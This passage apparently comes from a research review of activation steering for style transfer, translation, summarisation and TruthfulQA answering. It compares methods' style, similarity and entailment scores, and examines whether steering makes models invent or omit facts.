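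The first of seven baselines, simple prompting, shows the model the exemplar and asks it to imitate the style. Two existing methods, STYLL and RG, have the model describe the style before rewriting, and aspect prompting does this for a list of aspects. Two steering baselines each use a single direction. One is the style vector of Konen and colleagues, and the other is a "global" vector computed by contrasting the exemplar with neutral paraphrases. The last baseline, TinyStyler, is a small model trained to imitate authors.

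The table gives the Reddit results, with Llama before the slash and Qwen after it. The style score is the cosine similarity between LUAR authorship embeddings, which Tran and colleagues rescale as (1 + cosine)/2, so 0.5 means a cosine of zero. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the exemplar, allowing gaps. Length is the output's length divided by the source's.

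| Method | Style (LUAR) | Similarity to source | Overlap with exemplar | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 0.849 / 0.770 | 0.293 / 0.607 | 0.591 / 0.411 | 23.5 / 14.3 |
| STYLL | 0.636 / 0.651 | 0.541 / 0.699 | 0.092 / 0.084 | 11.9 / 13.0 |
| RG | 0.634 / 0.653 | 0.635 / 0.796 | 0.080 / 0.074 | 10.2 / 25.6 |
| Aspect prompting | 0.654 / 0.653 | 0.597 / 0.662 | 0.111 / 0.113 | 13.7 / 17.3 |
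| Konen and colleagues' vector | 0.637 / 0.651 | 0.573 / 0.729 | 0.065 / 0.057 | 3.4 / 2.2 |
| Global vector | 0.626 / 0.660 | 0.712 / 0.770 | 0.065 / 0.045 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| TinyStyler (own model) | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| Multi-aspect steering | 0.656 / 0.665 | 0.681 / 0.821 | 0.039 / 0.044 | 0.9 / 1.3 |

Simple prompting has by far the highest style score, but only because the model was largely repeating the target author's own posts, which already match that author's style. With Llama, the outputs had little to do with the source text, were more than 23 times as long and overlapped heavily with the exemplar. Tran and colleagues therefore grey out these results.

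Among the other methods, multi-aspect steering has the highest LUAR score with both models, by a small margin. With Qwen it leads on all three tasks, though on tweets it only narrowly beats the global vector, 0.742 to 0.740. Its clearest advantage on Reddit is that its outputs stay close to the source's length and borrow little from the exemplar.

### Length and the comparison with TinyStyler

The comparison with TinyStyler is harder to interpret. TinyStyler's rewrites were 4.4 times as long as the source on Reddit and 2.3 times as long on Twitter, and longer texts contain more stylistic features for a style embedding to detect. On Reddit, TinyStyler scores 0.788 on another style embedding, StyleCAV, well above multi-aspect steering's 0.676 with Llama and 0.678 with Qwen. But TinyStyler was built around embeddings of that kind, so the measure may favour it.

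On the long-form task the problem runs the other way. TinyStyler's outputs were only 0.32 times as long as the source, so they must have lost a great deal of detail, yet their similarity to the source was still 0.703. Similarity also says little about added text. On Reddit, RG's rewrites with Qwen averaged more than 25 times the length of the source and scored 0.796. (A few very short posts could inflate that average.)

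A prompted rewriting system that softens emotional language shows more clearly that similarity scores can barely change when a rewrite adds unsupported content. This makes them a weak check for invented facts. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) compares the system's output with and without supplementary text. Average similarity to the source was 0.846 without the additions and 0.827 with them. A second model judged whether one text implied the other, and the share of pairs that passed fell from 95.1% to 27.8% with the additions. Most of the rest were neutral, meaning that they neither followed from the original nor contradicted it.

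Tran and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the outputs directly. Excluding ties, it preferred multi-aspect steering with Qwen to TinyStyler in 71% of comparisons on Reddit, 81% on Twitter and 94% on the long-form task. Human readers also tended to prefer it on Reddit. Because the prompt told GPT-4.1 to judge style and disregard factual content, its preferences don't show that the rewrites preserved the facts.

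### Where meaning suffers

The best automatic check on content in this benchmark is MIS, an entailment score that tests whether the source and the output imply each other. An addition breaks the implication from source to output, and an omission breaks the reverse. The score should change in both cases, but it can't separate additions from omissions because it combines both directions in one number.

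| Task and model | Similarity, multi-aspect | Similarity, global vector | Entailment, multi-aspect | Entailment, global vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Llama | 0.681 | 0.712 | 0.575 | 0.558 |
| Reddit, Qwen | 0.821 | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Twitter, Llama | 0.551 | 0.704 | 0.479 | 0.647 |
| Twitter, Qwen | 0.748 | 0.707 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| Long-form, Llama | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.408 | 0.245 |
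| Long-form, Qwen | 0.863 | 0.836 | 0.521 | 0.484 |

With Qwen, the multi-aspect method beats the global vector on both measures in every task. With Llama on tweets, it scores much lower on similarity (0.551 against 0.704). Its entailment score is also lower (0.479 against 0.647), which suggests that some meaning was lost. The lower similarity alone could reflect a greater change in style, since the multi-aspect method also scored higher on StyleCAV (0.763 against 0.567).

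Tran and colleagues suggest that Llama's weaker similarity scores relative to TinyStyler come from the underlying model rather than from steering. That can't be the whole explanation for tweets, because the global vector ran on the same Llama model. Llama's steered tweets differed in length from their sources by 46% on average, and about two-thirds of that difference was shortening, which suggests omissions.

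Some of the sample outputs from Reddit lose or change part of the source's meaning. One source argues that the footballer Wayne Rooney is not for sale because his manager, José Mourinho, still thinks he can play an important part at the club. The steered version leaves out Mourinho and his opinion and just tells the other person that they are "soooo wrong". Another source says that the midfielder Marco Verratti signs a contract extension "every year or so", but the output, in a jumble of capitals and misspellings, mentions a single extension. A third output keeps nearly all of its source's argument about the name of a football trick. These examples can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

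With Llama, even a simple change of formality substantially reduced similarity to the source text. On entertainment questions and answers, multi-aspect steering scored 0.604 on similarity when making text informal and 0.497 when making it formal, compared with 0.726 and 0.588 for the global vector. With Qwen, multi-aspect steering scored 0.775 and 0.732. The formal rewrites were also about twice as long as their sources, so they may contain additions that nobody checked.

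The paper does not report a count of fabrications for any of these tasks. Its main results also don't include an unsteered rewrite of the same texts, so they can show which method did better but not how much meaning steering itself removed.

### How the search chooses a steering strength

A steering strength that barely affects one text can make another collapse, so Tran and colleagues search for a separate λ for each input.

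1. It takes one sample text and tries a λ halfway between 0 and 1. If the output is acceptable, it tries the upper half of the range next, and otherwise the lower half. It keeps halving until the range is narrower than 0.01.
2. For each new text, it starts from the average of the strengths chosen so far.
3. If the output at that strength is acceptable, it raises λ in steps of 0.05 until the text degenerates, then steps back. If the output has already degenerated, it lowers λ until the text recovers.
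4. It fine-tunes λ within the surrounding interval, looking for the highest value of an objective J.

An output is unacceptable if its ending repeats the passage just before it, or if it reaches the length limit while the model gives less than a 10% probability to stopping. It also fails if a collapse penalty P exceeds 5. For an acceptable output of |y| tokens, the objective is

J(λ) = λ|y| / (1 + P)

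P = a · CE + b · KL − c · H

Here a, b and c are fixed weights. Cross-entropy (CE) and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) both grow as the steered model's word probabilities move away from the unsteered model's. H is the entropy of the steered probabilities, which drops when they concentrate on a few words. Stronger steering therefore raises J until the output becomes too strange.

Suppose a casual rewrite of the clinic notice has 30 tokens. If P is 1 at λ = 0.4, then J = 0.4 × 30 / 2 = 6. If P rises to 2 at λ = 0.5, J falls to 5, so the search selects 0.4. If the output at 0.4 also included the two tokens "with flu" and P stayed the same, J would rise from 6 to 6.4, so the invented illness would improve the score. Leaving out "at noon" instead would lower J from 6 to 5.6, but only because the text would be shorter.

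The objective doesn't compare the output with the source. The drift penalty may indirectly prevent some factual errors, since the unsteered model has the source in its context and will often assign a low probability to a wrong name. But it will also assign a low probability to much of the new style, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. The search therefore guards against gibberish but can still accept a fluent false statement.

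### The trade-off curve and the unsteered row

Tran and colleagues also ran Llama on the Reddit development set at several fixed strengths, including λ = 0. Some of the style scores from these runs are negative, so they appear to be plain cosines and aren't comparable with the rescaled scores above.

| λ | Style (StyleCAV) | Style (LUAR) | Similarity to source | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
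| 0 (unsteered) | −0.196 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.724 |
| 0.1 | −0.220 | 0.118 | 0.863 | 0.910 |
| 0.2 | −0.093 | 0.128 | 0.880 | 0.912 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| 0.4 | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.874 | 0.827 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.247 | 0.761 | 0.704 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.274 | 0.689 | 0.617 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.312 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 0.8 | 0.329 | 0.352 | 0.444 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
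| Chosen by search | 0.480 | 0.303 | 0.694 | 0.643 |

The StyleCAV style score peaks at λ = 0.5. Similarity to the source is already falling by then, and it drops steeply at higher values. The LUAR style score keeps rising to the end of the range, where the output has little to do with its source, so tuning λ on LUAR alone would select the setting in the table that preserves content worst.

For this model and task, moderate steering seems to preserve meaning about as well as no steering. The unsteered model also paraphrases, and its rewrites score only 0.807 in similarity to the source. At λ = 0.3 and 0.4, the steered rewrites are closer to the source than the unsteered ones, and their style has already moved well towards the target. At λ = 0.5, similarity is 0.149 lower than at 0.3 but only 0.046 lower than without steering. Entailment is 0.020 lower than without steering, and the change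 in style is large.

The reason weak steering improves similarity is unclear, but it may make the model copy more of the source. The word-matching score METEOR rises from 0.591 without steering to 0.863 at λ = 0.1, where the style has hardly changed. Copying wouldn't fully explain the result at λ = 0.3, where the style has shifted and similarity is highest. These are averages from one small model, so I would not put much weight on the exact shape of the curve.

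With StyleCAV, the search produced a higher style score than any fixed strength. Compared with λ = 0.5, it gained 0.071 in style but lost 0.067 in similarity, and it beat λ = 0.6 on both. With Qwen, it improved on a fixed 0.5 in both measures, raising StyleCAV's style score from 0.704 to 0.756 and its similarity from 0.819 to 0.848. For Konen and colleagues' vector, the search raised similarity from 0.485 to 0.720 while style barely changed. A fixed 0.5 was evidently too strong for that vector, so comparing methods at one shared λ can make a usable direction look destructive.

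The loss of meaning also depends on which aspect of style is steered. In tests of single directions on the same development set, the syntax direction raised StyleCAV to 0.333 and scored 0.719 on entailment, almost the same as no steering. Figurative language had the highest StyleCAV of any single aspect, at 0.463, but the lowest entailment of the six main aspects, at 0.560. Entailment may overstate this loss, since a good metaphor does not literally follow from the plain statement it replaces.

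### Translating in one translator's style

Literary translation is another way to hold content fixed. The foreign-language original determines what the English should say, and two published translations of the same novel show how much the style can vary. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used novels in seven languages and steered three small models towards the style of one of each novel's two human translators.

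They built their plain steering vector by contrasting 20 passages by the target translator with the model's translations of the same passages, so the subject matter should largely cancel out. They also tried a more selective method with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. They picked the 40 features that best distinguish the translator from the model, raised those typical of the translator, lowered those typical of the model, and converted the result back into activations.

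A classifier for each novel estimated the probability that an output was by the target translator. On average, these classifiers were 86% accurate at distinguishing texts by the two translators and the model. The quality scores come from Comet, a model that evaluates machine translations. Each cell below gives the classifier's probability, then the Comet score.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
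|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.10, 0.69 | 0.08, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.70 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24, 0.69 | 0.31, 0.73 | 0.32, 0.73 |
| Plain steering vector | 0.22, 0.67 | 0.24, 0.70 | 0.36, 0.70 |
| Sparse-feature steering | 0.27, 0.70 | 0.33, 0.72 | 0.31, 0.72 |

Scalena and colleagues find that sparse-feature steering roughly triples or quadruples style probability without lowering Comet scores, and they conclude that it preserves translation quality. But they used the target translator's version as the Comet reference, so an output that picks up the translator's wording will tend to score higher even if it is no more accurate. This could hide a loss of accuracy. Scoring against the other translator's version would have removed much of this advantage.

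One German example shows how that might happen. The original speaker addresses a lieutenant, and the unsteered translation keeps the rank. The steered translation has "sir" instead, yet its Comet score is higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.76. In translating a Chinese poem, unsteered Gemma 2 2B wrote of plum blossoms where the original has pomegranate, while one version of sparse-feature steering produced the right flower. Steering was meant to change style, but it also changed the content of both passages. The study doesn't count fabrications or other errors, so it is unknown whether steering introduces more errors than it corrects.

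The main results use λ = 5 for sparse-feature steering. Quality began to fall at about 10, and at higher strengths, up to 150, the output was mostly nonsense. For some languages, the classifier still classified this output as human-written with near certainty. It attributed one passage made up mostly of the word "goodness" to a published translator of *Around the World in Eighty Days*. Comet did detect the problem, with a score of about 0.2.

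### Writing from an outline

A looser design replaces the source text with an outline. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, gave Qwen3 4B a bullet-point outline of a computer-science paper and asked for an abstract in the style of the paper's author. They built each steering vector by taking the model's activations on three of the author's other abstracts and subtracting its activations on neutral abstracts it had written for the same papers. An outline omits the original wording, so copying from the source is less of a problem, but it also omits detail, which leaves the model more gaps to fill.

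| Method, 203 authors | Attributed to the right author | On topic | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.0% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Steered | 34.5% | 97.5% | 94.3% |
| Real abstract | 53.2% | 97.0% | – |

The gain in style is seven more abstracts out of 203 attributed to the intended author. The unsteered model already reaches 31% attribution without any information about the author, because researchers tend to write about the same subjects and the classifier relies partly on subject matter. Popp and colleagues add that the small gain might reflect a general shift towards human-sounding abstracts, which they did not control for. Steering strength also mattered here, as applying the vector at all 36 layers instead of three cut attribution to 2.5% on the validation set.

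The topic scores are good, but they come from a very coarse check. A language model reads the abstract and the paper's introduction and decides whether they belong together. It was right 99.3% of the time in a validation test, but the mismatched abstracts in that test came from unrelated papers. An abstract that changed a reported accuracy from 85% to 95% would almost certainly pass as on topic, and Popp and colleagues did not count fabrications.

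## Summarisation experiments that look for invented facts

A summary has to leave things out, so missing details are often harmless and a checker can focus on what the summary adds or gets wrong. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) lists names, relations, times and quantities among the details that fluent summaries add without support from the article, and concludes that correcting them requires checking each claim individually.

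### Counting unsupported claims

To count fabrications, evaluators first split each summary into claims that can be true or false independently. For example, the summary "The clinic closes at noon on Friday because two nurses have flu" contains a time, a day, a reason and a diagnosis, and only the diagnosis is absent from the notice being summarised.

The next step is to test each claim in the summary against the source, using an entailment model, QuestEval-style question answering, or an LLM judge. These tests only need to check whether the source supports the summary, not the reverse, because a summary can leave things out.

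Finally, the researcher repeats the count on unsteered summaries of the same articles and subtracts it from the steered count. The numbers below are hypothetical and describe a model steered towards cheerfulness.

| 100 summaries | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 600 | 800 |
| Unsupported claims | 30 | 72 |
| Unsupported share | 5% | 9% |
| Unsupported claims that contradict the article | 12 | 20 |

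Steering adds 42 unsupported claims, partly because the steered summaries are longer. At the unsteered rate of 5%, their 800 claims would include 40 unsupported ones, 10 more than the unsteered summaries contain. The other 32 come from a higher rate of invention. Readers encounter all 42, but only those 32 are evidence that steering made each claim less reliable.

The result in the last row depends heavily on the definition of an invented fact. Counting only contradictions gives an increase of 8 and misses 34 additions that the article neither supports nor rules out, such as relieved customers in a story that mentions no customers.

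### What claim checkers get wrong

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes HallDetect, a tool that separates extracting claims from testing them, because one false claim is easy to overlook in an otherwise correct text. A small language model extracts the claims and is instructed to copy them word for word. If it paraphrased, it might correct an error before the checker received the claim. But copying probably makes some claims harder to check, such as "they apologised", which doesn't identify who "they" are.

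*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) checks AI-written scientific papers against the originals in two passes. First, GPT-5.4 extracts the claims and labels each one supported, contradictory or neutral. Neutral claims are absent from the original but reasonable and not in conflict with it. A coding agent with the original's source files and code then re-examines the contradictory claims to remove false alarms. It doesn't revisit the other claims, so it can't find contradictions that the first pass missed. The neutral label would also be lenient on steered summaries, because it would include plausible cheerful inventions.

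Some arithmetic shows how a checker's mistakes affect the comparison. Suppose that a share p of the claims is unsupported, that the checker flags a share a of those, and that it wrongly flags a share b of the supported ones. It then reports an unsupported share of

m = ap + b(1 − p)

and the difference between steered and unsteered summaries is

m_steered − m_unsteered = (a − b)(p_steered − p_unsteered)

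With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, true rates of 5% and 9% produce measured rates of 13.5% and 16.3%. Both measured rates are far too high, and the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.8, but the order of the two rates is still correct.

This works only if a and b are the same for both sets of summaries, and a change of style may alter them. If slang in the steered text raises b to 0.15, the model's measured rate would rise by nearly five points, to 18.25%, even if its true rate stayed at 5%. A checker for steered summaries therefore needs testing on faithful text in the target style. Good results on plain text may not carry over, and even the best judges in Jangra and de Wynter's study agreed only moderately with people about the facts in restyled texts.

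### Thirteen models and three kinds of source

Braun and colleagues steered summaries by 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised short chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three, and scientific papers averaging about 6,000 tokens in ten. Most settings used 250 randomly chosen source texts. They steered for sentiment, readability, toxicity and topic at 11 values of the steering strength λ from −5 to 5, including the unsteered control at 0.

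Each sentiment, readability and toxicity vector came from 100 contrast pairs written by Claude 3 Sonnet, and each topic vector came from 49 pairs of topic descriptions. The two texts in a readability pair should make the same claims, because they are a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same short article. A sentiment pair contains a positive and a negative sentence on the same topic, which will usually make different claims. The sentiment vector may therefore push the model towards good events as well as warm words, even without any conflict with a source.

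Steering changed the target properties. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at λ = 1 and 0.79 at λ = 2. Readability and topic also changed, but toxicity hardly rose until λ reached about 2, probably because of the models' safety training. Prompting had less effect on the smaller models but barely harmed summary quality.

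### From invention to repetition

Steering strengths above 2 caused heavy damage in every model, which Braun and colleagues describe in two stages. First, the model invents facts that fit the steered property, which they call attribute-congruent hallucinations. At still higher strengths, the text degenerates into repeated words associated with that property.

One of their examples, from the 1B Llama model, summarises an article about British energy bills. In the unsteered summary, bills rose by 55% in a decade although households used less energy. At λ = −1.5, which steers the model away from toxic language, the summary instead describes positive trends in families' energy and spending and a growing appreciation of warmth, then drifts into phrases such as "the positive and the supportive and the". At λ = −5, almost every word is "and". The example fits the description, though the stages overlap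 and begin well below a strength of 2.

Braun and colleagues found that sentiment steering led models to invent facts much more often than readability steering did. They explain that a cheerful summary of bad news conflicts with its source, and the model makes up details to resolve the conflict. Simple wording rarely creates such a conflict. They also found that larger models stayed coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, and suggest that the extra layers reduce some of the disturbance.

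### The contradictions people counted

The direct evidence on hallucination comes from people checking news summaries written by two Llama models. The table shows how many times the summaries contradicted the source, with 25 summaries per setting.

| Model and steered property | λ = −1.5 | λ = 0 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
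| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the two directions, sentiment steering added 5.5 contradictions for the small model and 2.5 for the larger one. Readability steering added 2 and 0.5. These differences agree with what Braun and colleagues describe. But if each count is a number of faulty summaries, a gap as large as the one between 10 and 4 would arise by chance about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The table's consistency is more persuasive, since seven of the eight steered counts exceed their control and the eighth equals it. However, the rows aren't independent, because they probably share the same unsteered summaries.

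The evidence that larger models invent fewer facts under steering is also mixed. The 8B model produced fewer contradictions than the 1B model in every setting, but sentiment steering multiplied its count by 3.5 and the 1B model's by about 2.4. Much of the 8B model's advantage may come from making fewer errors before steering.

The count covers only contradictions, at one steering strength in each direction, for two properties, two models and one kind of source. It leaves out added claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts, which may be the more common kind of invention. The paper's other findings about invented facts, including the order of the two stages and the behaviour of the other 11 models, are based on examples and automatic quality scores. The paper also doesn't report how many people checked the summaries or how often they agreed.

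### Faithfulness and fluency at each strength

To validate their automatic scores, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. It rated faithfulness to the source, fluency and simplicity separately. The last column gives BERTScore, which here measures similarity to a human-written reference summary.

| λ | Faithfulness | Fluency | Simplicity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
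| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The table doesn't name the steered property, but simplicity changes so much that it is almost certainly readability. If so, the scores are encouraging for moderate style steering. Between λ = 0 and λ = −1, simplicity drops from 0.80 to 0.17 while faithfulness falls by only 0.04. In the other direction, λ = 0.5 produces nearly all the available gain in simplicity, and stronger steering does more damage with no added benefit.

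The scores don't show that steering causes invented facts before it degrades the prose. At λ = 1.5, fluency has fallen by 0.29 and faithfulness by 0.09, and at λ = 2 fluency has again fallen more. This doesn't necessarily refute the two-stage account, because these scores are for readability steering, which Braun and colleagues consider less prone to invention, and an average can hide a few fluent fabrications. Sentiment steering would be the better test, but they give no matching table for it.

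### Three accounts of Finnair and one chat

Braun and colleagues print three summaries of a 2014 news article about the airline Finnair, all generated by the 1B Llama model, but not the article. Readers can check the summaries against other reports of the same events, although an error found this way might have come from the article rather than the model.

The story followed the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which The Washington Times (2014) reported that attackers had shot down over eastern Ukraine. A Finnair spokesman said that the company's planes had not used Ukrainian airspace since the spring, according to the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset. A flight-tracking site showed otherwise, but he dismissed this as speculation. On 18 July, Finnair tweeted "We were wrong. Apologies!", according to the travel blog Live from a Lounge, which reproduced the message. The Washington Times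 also reported that Singapore Airlines had separately angered people by announcing that its flights avoided Ukraine.

| λ | Claim in the summary | Reports of the events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | People accused Finnair of flying over Ukraine | A tracker showed a flight there and people asked about it | Roughly supported |
| −1.5 | MH17 crashed in western Ukraine | It came down in the east | Contradicted |
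| −1.5 | Finnair apologised for its lack of flights in Ukraine | It apologised for wrongly denying that it flew there | Contradicted |
| −1.5 | Finnair suggested that pilots' failings may have caused the crash | Attackers shot the plane down, and the reports mention no such suggestion | Unsupported |
| 0 | Finnair withdrew its denial and admitted flying over Ukraine | The tweet confirms this | Supported |
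| 0 | Finnair apologised for any inconvenience to passengers | The tweet apologises for being wrong | Unsupported |
| 1.5 | Finnair won praise for reassuring passengers | The reports mention a challenge to its denial, and no praise | Unsupported |
| 1.5 | Finnair's alliance partner was Singapore Airlines | The partner was Malaysia Airlines | Contradicted |
| 1.5 | Finnair admitted that it had not flown over Ukraine, to passengers' relief | It admitted that it had | Contradicted |

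The positive summary reverses the main event by turning an embarrassing admission into reassuring news, which is the kind of invention that Braun and colleagues describe. The negative summary adds damage to Finnair's reputation and a strange theory about the crash. But the wrong half of Ukraine and the wrong airline have no obvious connection with sentiment. They look more like general errors from a very small model disrupted by steering, and the article may have mentioned Singapore Airlines because that airline made its own announcement.

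The unsteered summary also contains doubtful claims. Besides the apology, it says critics called Finnair insensitive for deciding to avoid Ukraine, which may mix up the two airlines.

A second set of examples comes from Qwen 3 32B, a much larger model, at milder steering strengths. The source is a chat in which John asks Cassandra about homework and complains about his job. At λ = −1 the summary describes him as isolated, resentful and helpless, and at λ = 1 as engaged and open to solutions. These descriptions can hardly both be fair to the same short chat. All three versions give the same page and exercise numbers, so steering changed the account of John's feelings but kept these concrete facts. A claim checker might label much of the emotional description neutral, since people rarely state in a chat that they are not resentful.

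### Why overlap and coherence scores miss inventions

Braun and colleagues mostly measured content by comparing each summary with a human-written reference, using BERTScore and ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores. This made it practical to test many models and steering strengths. But a reference is only one possible summary, and their news dataset has two per article, each about a different topic. For a story about the US debt limit, one reference covers the dispute in Congress and the other covers the country's place in the world economy. A faithful summary would score lower if it were compared with the reference on the other topic. These scores may also miss invented facts, since changing "did fly" to "didn't fly" alters only a word or two and may barely lower the score.

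The results contain an example of each fault. In the readability results above, BERTScore falls from 0.60 to 0.54 between λ = 0 and λ = 1, although the judge's faithfulness score hardly changes. When the 8B Llama model is steered for sentiment, the overlap scores stay stable from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, while the human count of contradictions rises from 1 to 3 in one direction and to 4 in the other. Topic scores also stay largely unchanged at these strengths, so a topic check would have missed the added contradictions.

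BERTScore and the judge's faithfulness score fall together across the whole range of steering strengths, and Braun and colleagues take this as support for the automatic scores. Much of that agreement comes from the extremes, where the text has collapsed. The researchers acknowledge that automatic scores can't fully capture subtle hallucinations caused by strong steering.

Other research on steered summaries has not measured fabrication. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 style vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, partly on 125 summarisation tasks. They chose the layer and λ for each vector by maximising style strength while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. The target styles included screenplays, children's books and old-time radio, all of which can easily lead a model to invent scenes or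 speech. A well-formed screenplay full of invented dialogue could score highly on both style and coherence. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering towards an "evil" character might add hallucinations to a summary, but their scoring did not compare the summaries' facts or claims with the source.

They also chose the steering strengths using short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. Many styles were weaker when they applied the vectors to summaries, perhaps because summarising is an impersonal task. A strength that looks safe on open questions may therefore need changing for summaries, and any check for fabrication would have to be repeated at the new strength.

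### Steering only when the style is missing

If too much steering causes the damage, one remedy is to stop pushing once the text has the desired style. Braun and colleagues tested this as conditional steering. Before each token, they locate the current activation h on the line between the average activations for the negative and positive training texts, μ₋ and μ₊. With the negative average at 0 and the positive one at 1, the position is

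q = (h − μ₋) · (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|²

If q is above 1, the activation is already further along the vector than the average positive example, so they don't steer that token. Otherwise they add the vector.

In another example with two-number activations, μ₋ = (1, 1) and μ₊ = (2, 4). An activation of (3, 1) has q = (2 × 1 + 0 × 3) / 10 = 0.2, so it gets the full push. An activation of (4, 4) has q = (3 × 1 + 3 × 3) / 10 = 1.2, so it gets none. A single summary can contain some tokens that get the full push and others that get none.

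The method reduced the damage to text quality in Gemma 4B at λ = 1, but it also weakened control. Relative to ordinary steering, the effect on readability changed by −0.18 for news and −0.41 for scientific papers, while the degradation measure changed by −0.07 and −0.08. For sentiment in news, the effect changed by −0.12 and degradation by −0.05. The units are unclear, and the reported spread is often larger than the change. The comparison doesn't include ordinary steering at a lower λ, which would presumably also weaken both the effect and the damage.

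Braun and colleagues measured degradation with general quality scores, which don't show whether conditional steering prevents invented facts. There is reason to doubt that it does, because when a model steered towards cheerfulness has to report a plane crash, its activations will probably lie near the negative end of the line. The rule would therefore apply the full push when the requested tone conflicts most with the source.

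## Question-answering experiments that test whether a styled model stays truthful

When a model answers a question, no source text determines what the answer should contain. Researchers therefore score each styled answer separately for style and truth. The task is closer to how most people use a chatbot, but checking truth requires having the right answer and recognising it in an unusual style.

The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat popular misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. Because a model could avoid every falsehood by declining to answer, the benchmark also scores whether an answer is informative. The most useful figure is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

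Even that share doesn't show how often an answer is both truthful and in the target style. If 50 of a steered model's 100 answers are in the target style and 50 are truthful, the styled answers could all be true or all be false. Only a count of the answers that pass both tests would distinguish these cases.

### A style test with no truth score

In *DRESSing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen 1.5 14B towards the English of Shakespeare's plays and the Chinese of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century novel. Their method, DRESS, edits only some of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens. It picks the heads that best distinguish styled answers from plain ones and adjusts the steering strength at every token.

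They tested each style on 400 prompts. Half were general questions, and half were lines of dialogue from the plays or the novel. Many of these lines, such as a plea for forgiveness, have no true or false answer.

A classifier scored the style of each answer, and the content score was the answer's cosine similarity to the unedited model's answer to the same prompt. The model always output its most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the differences. In English, DRESS and inference-time intervention (ITI), an older method that also edits selected heads, both scored 99.5% on style, but DRESS scored higher on similarity, 73.3% against 70.5%. In Chinese, DRESS scored much higher than ITI on style, 97.0% against 84.7%, but almost the same on similarity.

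None of these scores measures truth. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for an overall rating, but the prompt covers only style and whether the answer responds fully to the question, so a false answer in fluent Shakespearean English could get full marks.

A truth score might have caught an error in one printed example. The question was which of "these" tourist attractions is the most visited, but no list was supplied. The unedited model responded with a request for more details, as did DRESS, in Shakespearean English. ITI instead produced an unsupported claim that the most visited places are the Great Wall of China, the Colosseum and a royal park in London.

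### Six methods on TruthfulQA

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) added the missing truth score in *StyliTruth*. They used the same model and the same two styles, but tested the model on TruthfulQA and a Chinese translation of it. They argue that steering for style causes a "truthfulness collapse" because some attention heads carry information about both style and truth. Their method, also called StyliTruth, steers for both at once and tries to stop the two edits from interfering with each other.

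The study compares StyliTruth with ITI, DRESS and three other methods. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses an ordinary steering vector, Vector prompt turns a prompt into a steering vector, and LM-Steer linearly transforms the model's output embeddings.

Shen and colleagues combine the scores in two steps. The first multiplies style accuracy, similarity to the unedited answer and fluency:

OA = style × similarity × fluency

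The second takes the harmonic mean of this result and TI, the share of answers that are both true and informative:

S-TI = 2 × OA × TI / (OA + TI)

| Method | English style | English true and informative | English S-TI | Chinese style | Chinese true and informative | Chinese S-TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Vector prompt | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
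| CAA | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| ITI | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| DRESS | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
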